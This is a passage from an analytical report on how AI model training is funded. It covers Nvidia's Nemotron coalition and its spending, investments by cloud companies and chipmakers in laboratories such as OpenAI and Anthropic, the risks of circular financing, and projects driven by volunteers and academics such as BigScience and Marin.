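Nvidia states that the model will train on DGX Cloud, its own cloud service, and that members will add data, evaluations and specialist knowledge. It lists no chip time from any member. Inc. Russia reported that the members had agreed to share computing resources, which can give the impression that each brings its own chips. That idea probably comes from the summary of Nvidia's announcement, which promises "shared expertise, data and compute."

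| Participant | Contribution, as announced |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | DGX Cloud for training; joint development of the base model |
| Mistral AI | Joint development of the base model |
| Black Forest Labs | Expertise in images, video and other media |
| Cursor | Performance requirements and test data from its coding tool |
| LangChain | Software and tests for agents that use tools over long tasks |
| Perplexity | Expertise in developing models and AI products |
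| Reflection AI | Expertise in building dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Work on voice and on a wider range of languages |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Collaboration on data |
| Prime Intellect, from June 2026 | More than 2,500 reinforcement learning environments, with software to run them |

Prime Intellect (2026) also used the phrase about shared compute when it joined on 4 June. It contributes environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and the software around them. Naver, H Company and Nous Research had also joined by then, bringing the membership to twelve besides Nvidia. When Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 on 1 December, it credited the coalition with "data, expertise and domain intelligence" and did not mention compute. The public record therefore points to Nvidia as the supplier of the chips, and "shared compute" most likely means that Nvidia makes its compute available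 for the joint project.

Even the contributions in the table are only loosely promised. Nvidia wrote that members "may contribute" their expertise, and under the legal notice below the announcement, none of it counts as a commitment. Such notices are routine, but the announcement also includes no voting rules and, unlike Sematech's terms, no dues or notice period for leaving. The coalition resembles a sponsor with helpers more than the consortium Lambert has in mind.

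This looseness does Nvidia little harm, since the training run does not depend on members' money. Like Nvidia, many of the members sell products that complement the models. Prime Intellect, for example, offers a hosted service on which customers can adapt Nemotron, and LangChain makes tools for building agents on top of models. A better free model helps them find customers, and they had already built much of their contribution for their own business. Prime Intellect releases its contribution under open licences, so outsiders also get it for free. Mistral and Reflection have a less obvious motive because they build competing models, though Mistral gets to shape a large model without paying for the chips.

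The project has not yet released a Nemotron 4 model for download. In August, people working on it told The Information that the largest version would have at least a trillion parameters and could be ready by late autumn, according to BNN Bloomberg. Nvidia did not confirm this. Nvidia now plans to release Nemotron 4 Super first, in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* reports that Ultra and Lightning versions will follow and that two cybersecurity companies have joined the coalition. It lists Baseten, H Company, Mistral, Naver, Nous Research and Perplexity among the companies that helped with Super.

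### How much Nvidia spends on open models

The best-known figure comes from Wired, which cited a financial filing in reporting that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight models. The Decoder reported that the spending would be spread over five years and that Nvidia executives had confirmed the plans to Wired. Keegan repeated the figure in Sherwood News.

The filing is broader. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* quotes it as describing multi-year agreements to buy cloud services for "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". Nvidia's research and development includes designing chips, and DGX Cloud also serves customers. Given what the executives told Wired, some of the $26 billion must pay for Nemotron, but the filing does not specify an amount for it. The total was $12.6 billion three months earlier. The payments run through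 the 2031 fiscal year and peak at $6 billion a year in 2027 and 2028.

More recent totals are larger and even less specific. Nvidia's cloud agreements came to $29 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Together with data-centre leases, they came to $74 billion, which implies about $45 billion of leases, and the combined figure rose to $102 billion in the next quarter. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) lists chip design and testing, AI model development and software for self-driving vehicles among the uses. The $102 billion therefore covers computing capacity reserved for all of Nvidia's research, and Nvidia will pay it over many years.

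Even if all of the original $26 billion went to open models, it would average $4.3 billion a year over six years, whereas OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. The sum is small for Nvidia, which made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the October quarter. The peak payment of $6 billion equals about eight days of that profit. Nvidia's research and development budget is a tighter limit. The company spent $6.3 billion on all research and development in the quarter to April 2026, and a programme on the scale of OpenAI's would take up most of that.

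Chip time also costs Nvidia less than it would cost another donor. When Nvidia rents machines from a cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, part of the rent pays for those chips. If half the rent does, and Nvidia earned its usual margin on the sale, it has already received about 37 cents of each dollar of rent as gross profit. Nvidia saves this money only if it would not otherwise have sold the chips. During a shortage, it could have sold them to someone else, so the saving mostly disappears.

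### Buying a team and a distribution platform

Nvidia has also bought expertise. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $6 billion to license the model-building software of Poolside, an American and French start-up that specialises in AI for programming, and to hire 109 of its staff (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). It also invested $1 billion in Poolside, at a valuation of $12 billion before the investment. According to Inc. Russia, the licence is non-exclusive, the founders stay at Poolside, and the engineers who move will work on Nemotron.

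Poolside's history helps explain why it agreed. In late 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. The company then concluded that by 2027 it would not have enough compute to compete with frontier models. It had the team and the software but could not pay for the chips, which Nvidia had.

The price also suggests how much Nvidia values what a team learns before a final run. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, $6 billion would rent about 2.2 billion H100-hours, roughly eleven times the estimate for GPT-4.5's training run. The comparison is loose, because Nvidia may also have paid to keep the team away from competitors, and part of the money goes to Poolside's investors. Still, a consortium that secures chips may find that the expertise to use them is expensive too.

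Poolside's founders told shareholders that the deal would help stop a few companies from controlling advanced AI, and insisted that it was not an acquisition. The distinction matters legally because a licence combined with job offers can avoid the review that a merger would face. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside* notes that lawmakers have criticised such arrangements for this reason.

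On 3 September, Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face outright. The platform hosts more than 3 million models and has over 18 million users, but it does not train its own models. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* divides the $12.93 billion price into about $11.9 billion for investors and up to about $1 billion in shares to retain staff. Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said open AI now needed more resources and visibility.

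The purchase of Hugging Face fits the complement argument better than Nemotron does. Hugging Face makes every open model easier to find and use, including Chinese ones, so Nvidia can gain from models that other companies paid to train. But owning the platform would let Nvidia favour its own chips, for instance by making models easier to run on them. Huang has promised that the site will stay open to all and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips.

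Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to two people quoted in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report. The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials routinely ask companies about proposed mergers, and the investigation may lead to no action.

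### Political allies and rival chipmakers

A ban or heavy restrictions on open-weight models would destroy the benefit that Nvidia is paying for. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the US government not to crack down on these models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Palantir, IBM, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X.

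The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories argued that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, and they did not mention China or Moonshot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Constantin points out that these three sell closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. Several signatories also have a commercial interest, because they sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models. For them, the letter resembles Olson's campaign for a lower tax, in which every ally is welcome. Signing also costs far less than funding a training run, so the list of signatories is poor evidence of who would fund one.

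Other chipmakers have put money into open AI on a much smaller scale. AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Google and Amazon joined Nvidia in Hugging Face's $235 million funding round in 2023, which Salesforce led. It made sense for competitors to jointly fund a platform that works with every company's chips, but the largest of them will own it if the sale goes through.

AMD has mainly sought customers directly, through deals with AI laboratories and cloud operators that NDTV reports are worth billions of dollars. For a chipmaker with a small market share, such a deal has a clear advantage over a free model because it commits the customer to that chipmaker's products. Most users of a free model would run it on the chips they already had, usually Nvidia's. AMD might still gain from a model built to run especially well on its hardware, but it would have to win over many users to recover the cost.

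Google designs chips and also sells access to its closed Gemini models. Releasing an excellent free model could bring customers to Google's cloud but take them away from Gemini. Nvidia has no comparable business in selling closed models, which is one reason it has less to lose by giving models away.

### How the support could end

Nvidia's willingness to give models away depends partly on those models not competing too closely with its customers' own. In its December 2025 announcement, Nvidia suggested sending the hardest tasks to closed frontier models and the rest to Nemotron. The search company Perplexity, a coalition member, already divides work between open and closed models. As long as customers use Nemotron this way, it does little harm to OpenAI or Anthropic. A trillion-parameter model built with Poolside's engineers could do more harm, and Keegan expects that large models of its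 own could bring Nvidia into competition with some of its biggest AI customers.

Nvidia also has money at stake in the frontier laboratories that buy its chips. By August 2026 it had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in them, according to Fortune (2026). It has also guaranteed payments on a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. ABC Color reports that these guarantees could reach $105 billion, but that they start only as each building enters service, from the 2029 fiscal year, and that Nvidia has paid nothing on them so far. If free models cut deeply into OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia could lose chip orders, see its investment fall in value and have to cover OpenAI's rent. Nvidia therefore has more reason to hold the coalition back as the coalition's models get closer to the frontier.

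Support could also fade if the threat that prompted it passes. Chen Jing, an analyst at a Chinese technology research institute, accepts that free models sell chips but told Tao that Nvidia is spending defensively, in response to Chinese models. He thinks the spending could lose priority once that pressure eases. If he is right, Nvidia would spend the most while Chinese developers are releasing strong models, when users need Nemotron least, and might cut back when those developers stop.

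A fall in chip sales could lead Nvidia to spend either more or less on free models. They would be more useful for creating demand, but Nvidia would have less profit and a tighter research budget to pay for them. Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that rental prices at some cloud providers had fallen by up to 40 percent, though the drop may be local or temporary. The Tom's Hardware article suggests that Nvidia may promote open models to get companies to buy their own hardware. Losing market share to rival chips would damage the programme more, because Nvidia would then be paying to create demand for its competitors' products.

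The decision also depends heavily on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Tom's Hardware calls him arguably the Western industry's biggest supporter of open models, and a successor might judge the same costs and benefits differently. Huang resigned on 11 November 2026 after press reports about his personal relationships, and the board reinstated him on 22 November, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Five days before his return, the interim chief executive had said that the board would not take him back. Nvidia continued the programme after he returned, announcing Nemotron 4 nine days later.

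Nvidia could withdraw much of its support for Nemotron without cancelling it, by delaying the largest models, no longer publishing the training data or keeping its best version for paying customers. Coalition members that wanted to train a successor would then need to find their own cluster. Poolside tried to do that but had only six weeks to raise $2 billion, and failed.

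## What do cloud and chip companies get when they fund a laboratory?

OpenAI and Anthropic have raised far more money than Poolside needed for its cluster, partly from the companies that supply their computing power. In the usual deal, a cloud company or chipmaker invests in a laboratory, and the laboratory agrees to spend heavily on the investor's machines. Free-riding is less of a problem here than in an open-model consortium because the laboratories keep the weights of their leading models private, and the investor gets shares, a large customer and often the right to resell the models.

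### One dollar through a deal

Suppose a cloud company pays $1 for new shares in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends 80 cents of it on the company's cloud. The machines that do the work cost the cloud company 50 cents, which for simplicity it pays at the start.

| Event | Cloud company's accounts | Laboratory's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company buys the shares | $1 investment, an asset | $1 of new capital, not revenue |
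| The laboratory uses the cloud | 80 cents of revenue, 50 cents of cost | 80 cents of cost |
| A later investor pays twice as much per share | Up to $1 of gain, but no cash | No change |

The cloud company reports a profit of 30 cents on sales paid for with its own money. It has spent $1 on shares and 50 cents on providing the service, and got 80 cents back, so the shares have taken a net 70 cents of its cash. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, it has in effect bought the shares at a 30 percent discount. In a shortage there is no discount, because another customer would have paid the same 80 cents.

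Gains on the shares can be much larger than the profit on the cloud contract. Amazon valued its roughly $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $74.2 billion in an April 2026 filing, according to Fortune (2026). More than half of that was in convertible notes, loans that the investor can exchange for shares. When a laboratory's value rises, these notes become worth more, and accounting rules require the laboratory to report the increase as a loss. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Its operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $693 million.

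A laboratory's cloud contract may require it to pay even if its income falls short. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and pay the difference if it uses less. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a similar term in Anthropic's contract with Google. The laboratory therefore bears the cost of overestimating its needs, as long as it can pay.

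If the laboratory cannot pay, the cost falls on the cloud company. Suppose the laboratory in the example fails after using 40 cents of compute. The cloud company has spent $1.50 and received 40 cents, and its shares are worthless. If other customers rent the machines for the remaining 40 cents, it loses 70 cents, the same as if the laboratory had used its full order and then failed. If nobody rents them, it loses $1.10, which is more than it invested.

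### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the terms without judging whether anyone had broken the law. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a given term.

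Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, OpenAI had promised to spend "billions" with Microsoft. Anthropic had promised at least $3 billion to Google and at least $4 billion to Amazon, not counting anything it added when Amazon made its second $4 billion investment. Staff called this "circular spending" and thought it might be a way for the cloud companies to limit their possible losses. At least one company had said publicly that it made its investment and cloud decisions separately, but documents from several companies linked the two. One company listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One cloud company saw little risk in building capacity for its partner, since it could resell that capacity or use it internally if the laboratory ran out of money.

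The cloud companies received significant equity or rights to profits, though Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. According to press reports, Microsoft could receive at most $92 billion in profits from OpenAI. Several agreements also gave the cloud company a share of the laboratory's revenue. At least one gave the cloud company's executives the right to consult with the laboratory's leaders, and at least one gave the company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

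Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Another, subtler restriction effectively prevented a laboratory from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud, or from keeping a better version for its own customers.

Staff found that the laboratories received much larger discounts than some that cloud companies advertised, but couldn't tell how they compared with discounts in other private deals. A dollar invested in a laboratory may therefore buy more compute than a dollar of credits at list price.

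The cloud companies also gained knowledge. One saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another saw the partnership as a stopgap until its own model became competitive. Laboratories helped design their partners' chips, which gave at least one cloud company a way to keep a major developer from training only on a rival's chips. The cloud companies get such information with their investment, while members of an open consortium would have to negotiate for it or pay dues.

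### The three partnerships in 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement in April 2026, so OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, provided it launches them on Microsoft's first. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft kept its $135 billion stake, the largest in OpenAI, and will receive 20 percent of OpenAI's sales until 2030, up to an undisclosed limit. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's technology. Its licence to the models continues after 2032 but is not exclusive, and OpenAI will stop giving it frontier research that it doesn't need for selling the products. The companies also removed a clause that could have cut Microsoft off if OpenAI built a system that could outperform people at most economically valuable work.

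Microsoft gave up exclusivity while its revenue from OpenAI was growing quickly. That revenue, including the revenue share, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ*. In the following quarter alone it was $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. At that rate, Microsoft receives as much from OpenAI in about four months as it had invested in the company by January 2025. Microsoft does not disclose how much of this revenue is profit, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of June.

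Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest another $20 billion, Mint reports. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Even if Amazon provides the full $48 billion, Anthropic must spend more than twice that on Amazon's cloud, so most of the money for that has to come from customers and other investors. The agreement limits Amazon's stake in Anthropic to 12 percent and gives it no votes, board seat or board observer.

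Google's involvement has grown most. Alphabet has pledged Anthropic up to $40 billion, depending on performance milestones, according to Catenaa. Alphabet also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock when Anthropic listed. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033. Google has also agreed to back lease payments at five data-centre sites Anthropic uses, which helped secure a $35 billion loan, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's $750 billion AI deals spark AI bubble fears*. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, possibly the same loan, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

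Neither laboratory depends on a single supplier any longer. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has a contract with Microsoft worth at least $44.9 billion. But minimum spending commitments can tie a laboratory to a supplier almost as firmly as exclusivity did. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic can leave its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. It can leave its contract with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

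The cloud companies also earn money by distributing a laboratory's models. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, or $351 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon can therefore profit from Anthropic by owning shares in it, renting it computers and selling its models, even while Amazon sells models of its own.

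### Chipmakers that invest in their customers

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would in turn fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). The letter was not binding. By February, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the sum "never a commitment", and Nvidia instead put $30 billion into a $122 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*. Nvidia therefore supplied about a quarter of the round, for roughly 3.5 percent of the company. OpenAI's finance chief has said the company spends the money it raises mainly on Nvidia's chips.

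AMD offered its own shares to OpenAI, whereas cloud and chip companies usually receive shares in the laboratories they fund. Under terms that AMD disclosed in October 2025, OpenAI received warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI can use the first batch once it deploys one gigawatt of AMD chips, and the rest as its purchases rise to six gigawatts. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's share price must reach a series of targets, the highest of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

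The warrants work like a discount that grows with the size of the order. AMD pays no cash, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller share of the company. Accounting rules treat shares given to a customer as a price cut, so the warrants also reduce AMD's reported revenue. The warrants give OpenAI a reason to help the chips succeed, and OpenAI's engineers have been preparing software for AMD's new Helios systems. AMD expected the first Helios systems to enter service in the second half of 2026. AMD has a more common arrangement with Anthropic, in which it will buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and supply computing capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion, CNA reports.

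Nvidia also invests in laboratories that release open weights. Besides Poolside, it has backed Reflection AI, which has raised more than $2 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Many venture capitalists avoid these laboratories because they doubt that a free model can earn enough, or because they already own shares in closed laboratories. Joe Floyd, an investor in the open-weight start-up Arcee AI, told Mint that other investors had refused to join him because Arcee's success would hurt their holdings in Anthropic or OpenAI. Nvidia also owns shares in both companies, but it can offset some of any loss by selling chips to whoever runs the open models.

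### Stargate shares the cost of buildings

Stargate is a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. CNA reports that the four expect to share the costs. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, $500 billion would pay for about 13 gigawatts of capacity.

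The partners share the cost of buildings, power and machines, which OpenAI uses to train and run its own models. A share in a data centre gives its owner a claim on rent, but no right to the model's weights and no say in what OpenAI trains. This makes the joint venture easier to sustain than a model consortium, because the partners need to agree on sites, costs and rents, but not on the size of the model or its training data. If OpenAI leaves, they can look for another tenant.

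Data-centre owners need a tenant whose promise to pay rent satisfies lenders. If the owners of a one-gigawatt data centre supply a fifth of the cost and borrow the remaining $30 billion, each percentage point of interest costs them $300 million a year. OpenAI is unprofitable, so lenders charge less if a richer company guarantees its rent. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus, a separate project, serves this purpose. In Mint's *Nvidia’s $750 billion circular financing loop*, Viram Shah, who runs an investment firm, compares such a guarantee to a father co-signing his son's home loan. A supplier that buys shares can lose only what it paid for them, whereas a guarantor pays nothing at first and may owe far more later.

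### Is the money going round in circles?

Critics worry that suppliers are financing their own sales and so making demand look stronger than it is. *Who's paying whom?* (Liu and Mishra) cites a central bank's finding that 55.2 percent of investment in AI firms came from other AI firms. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026) reports that Nvidia held $99 billion of shares in its customers in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from higher share prices rather than new investment. Francis considers the telecoms boom of the late 1990s the closest precedent. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products, reported the sales as revenue and later wrote off the loans.

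The International Monetary Fund warned in October 2026 that a supplier's investments lose value just when its sales to the same customers are in trouble. The cloud company in the example loses $1.10 in this case. If one laboratory failed, its competitors might rent the machines it had used, but a general fall in demand for AI would leave the supplier with worthless shares, unpaid customer bills and idle machines at once. The supplier may also have unavoidable bills of its own. By June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases, mostly for data centres, that had not yet begun.

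Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, put the off-balance-sheet obligations of the largest AI companies at more than $3 trillion, according to *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026). That figure, the largest in this debate, is the most they could owe on leases, energy contracts and guarantees of many kinds, so it covers much more than circular deals. Richter's heading for Barr's remarks on circular financing at smaller firms gives a figure of $100 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's report on financial stability, as summarised in Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, large companies that back small ones could absorb losses before they spread, but they could also lose much more than their balance sheets suggest. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* reports that the largest US banks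 have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and related borrowers.

Suppliers reply that they are financing real demand. Huang said in September that Nvidia puts in "a little bit of money" and gets a lot back. The sums partly support him, since even if customers had spent the whole $99 billion on Nvidia's chips, it would have paid for only about a quarter of Nvidia's sales. iG's *Qual o risco do investimento 'circular' entre empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, sees no systemic risk because backers such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are financially strong. Their strength protects lenders, but it does not show that the laboratories' customers will pay enough.

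Anthropic's accounts provide better evidence. Its customers now pay enough to cover its compute bill. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.29 billion in revenue, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Almost half of the revenue comes through its investors' clouds, but most of those sales are to outside businesses using Claude. Amazon's $13 billion is only about 9 percent of the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised by June.

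OpenAI's position is weaker. Microsoft's $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 was nearly twice OpenAI's own revenue for 2025. The periods overlap by only six months and OpenAI was growing, but investors' money must have covered a large part of its payments to Microsoft.

Anthropic's future bills are also much larger than its present ones. Its commitments come to more than $70 billion over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The longer-term figure averages over $100 billion a year, while sales in October 2026 were running at $81 billion a year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. In the third quarter, revenue per dollar of compute fell and the company returned to an operating loss, of $567 million. In November it priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026),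 in a sale due to raise about $79 billion before fees. That would cover roughly the first year of commitments, largely with money from outside the circle of cloud and chip companies, but for later years Anthropic needs either much higher sales or more investors.

A supplier's financial trouble can also hurt the laboratories. Anthropic warned investors that some of the companies building its computing capacity rely on borrowed money and other companies' guarantees, and that these suppliers may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all if they lose that support.

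## What do engineers, volunteers and donors contribute?

Companies pay most of the cost of training AI models, but individuals also contribute. Employees take part of their pay in shares, research teams give up their allotted chip time, volunteers work unpaid, and donors give money or chip time. These contributions are small compared with the billions that suppliers put in, but a university or non-profit project may have few other resources.

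### Shares and computing budgets

An employee who takes shares instead of some salary leaves the laboratory more cash for chips. Suppose an engineer who could earn $1 million a year in cash elsewhere accepts $400,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. The laboratory could use the $600,000 to rent about 219,000 H100-hours at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour. A thousand such engineers would free $600 million a year, more than the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final run. Existing shareholders bear the cost of the shares, as they do with AMD's warrants. The engineers bear the risk that their shares will lose value.

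Some owners also promise to give away shares. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. With earlier pledges by founders and employees, about a fifth of its stock would go to public causes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*. The pledges don't reduce Anthropic's own compute bill, and the company has not earmarked them for anyone else's, but the fund could make large gifts to non-profits. At the top valuation reported before the listing, $2 trillion, its 5 percent would be worth $100 billion. One percent of that, $1 billion, would pay for about six training runs of 10^26 operations at the earlier estimate of $170 million each.

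Access to chips can also attract researchers, because chips are scarce inside AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called dividing them up "pain and suffering", and Fortune (2026) reported that even Nvidia's researchers are short of them. But an employer that promises a researcher a computing budget still pays for the chips. The researcher contributes to a joint run only by giving up some of that budget.

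There is no public record of employees paying for a large training run out of their salaries or savings. The cost makes it unlikely, since a run of 10^26 operations split among a team of 500 would cost each person $340,000.

### How Nvidia's research teams joined forces

Nvidia's researchers used to run overlapping projects that competed for chips. Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice presidents who lead the Nemotron programme, described this in a January 2026 interview, Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. One group would have a model and another a dataset, and they barely acknowledged each other in their papers. They also needed "k times the GPUs", where k is the number of independent efforts. Over roughly the year and a half before the interview, the teams had agreed to build one family of models together.

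Suppose three teams split 3,000 GPUs equally for 60 days, which gives each team 1.44 million GPU-hours. If they work together, they can put all 4.32 million into one much larger run, or train one model of the size each would have trained alone and use the remaining 2.88 million for experiments. The second option may be better, because most research compute goes to experiments and preparation, and separate teams can easily duplicate that work. According to Turing Post, Catanzaro says that training the model itself usually takes less than a third of the compute.

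Nvidia owned the chips, so the merger cost its researchers no money. They gave up some control over what to run and some individual credit, which matters to people who have built their careers on publications. Catanzaro considered barring staff from publishing AI papers unless they were clearly part of Nemotron. He dropped the idea because he expected it to cause resentment, and chose what he calls "invitation and not control". The three leaders first agreed among themselves to combine their work, then kept telling their teams that this would make Nemotron better.

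The Nemotron project has about twenty areas, each with a "pilot in command" who gathers proposals, organises experiments and records the decision for others to review. Staff submit ideas through an internal website. Teams test ideas individually in ablation studies, as academic researchers do. They also run integration studies, which combine up to a hundred ideas and test whether the result beats the previous version. An idea that works well alone can still fail this test, so a researcher who joins accepts that months of work may not reach the final model.

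By January 2026, about 500 people were working on Nemotron nearly full time, and Nvidia had invited about 2,000 to the project's staff meeting. Assuming the 500 cost $500,000 each, they would cost $250 million a year, more than a training run of 10^26 operations. Catanzaro says Nemotron's first purpose is to help Nvidia learn what future chips need to do, since customers keep the results of their most expensive experiments to themselves. Nvidia could not learn this by giving chips to another developer.

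Separate organisations would find such a merger harder, because no single employer pays all the staff and owns all the chips. Nathan Lambert, who conducted the interview, said that small teams at Ai2 and Hugging Face risk doing the same data project at the same time. He wanted them to coordinate better but had no good plan for how to do it.

Sharing a single machine is simpler. Stanford University's Marlowe cluster sets aside periods for one large "hero run" at a time. The first used 192 H100s to train PSI-32B, according to Marlowe's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*. Thirty days on that many chips is about 138,000 GPU-hours, worth $379,000 at the October transaction price. Other research groups can't use those hours, even if nobody pays for them.

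### What volunteers could and could not sustain

BigScience, an international research workshop, relied on volunteers to build its language model BLOOM, released in 2022. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries and 250 organisations took part, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government subsidised time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Participants wanted to learn skills, publish research and help build an open alternative.

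A thousand people each giving one hour a week for a year would supply about 52,000 hours, as much as 29 full-time employees. Some contributors probably took part during paid working hours, at their employers' expense. Such small contributions suit tasks that people can do separately, such as collecting data in many languages or writing tests. They are poorly suited to a final training run, because someone who understands the whole system has to be available when it fails. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects and found that collaboration is usually selective and concentrated in the early stages, then opens up to many more people after release.

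BigScience's volunteers did not go on to train a larger successor to BLOOM. Open software projects often keep their contributors for years, but a model gives people less reason to stay. Earlier research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that developers on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon leave for a newer one. A volunteer's fix to Linux carries over into later versions, but a language model goes out of date, and its successor needs another large block of chip time. Volunteers can't supply that by working longer, and lending their home computers raises technical problems of its own. BigScience's tools and data could outlast BLOOM, but each new model would have needed a new grant.

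### Marin's move from borrowed chips to a paid team

Marin also began as an academic project using another organization's computers, but it later gained a permanent staff. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024. Kilaru and Hall (2025) describe it in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* as an "open lab" that shares its experiments and training logs as well as the finished model. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers time on Google's AI chips, provided 512 processor cores. The first aim was to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model of the same size, and Marin 8B equalled or beat it on 16 of 19 tests. The team made some of the training decisions during training, as deadlines shifted and new data appeared.

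Training the next model, with 32 billion parameters, showed the limits of borrowed chips. Marin started on preemptible chips, which cost the owner little to lend because it can take them back at any time. One person kept the run going on most days, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Marin later described how the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, became unstable after about 70,000 training steps. The project had to change the model's architecture and move the run to a steadier cluster of older chips. In his *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), Hall says the project had more or less exhausted what one full-time employee could do with whatever chips were available.

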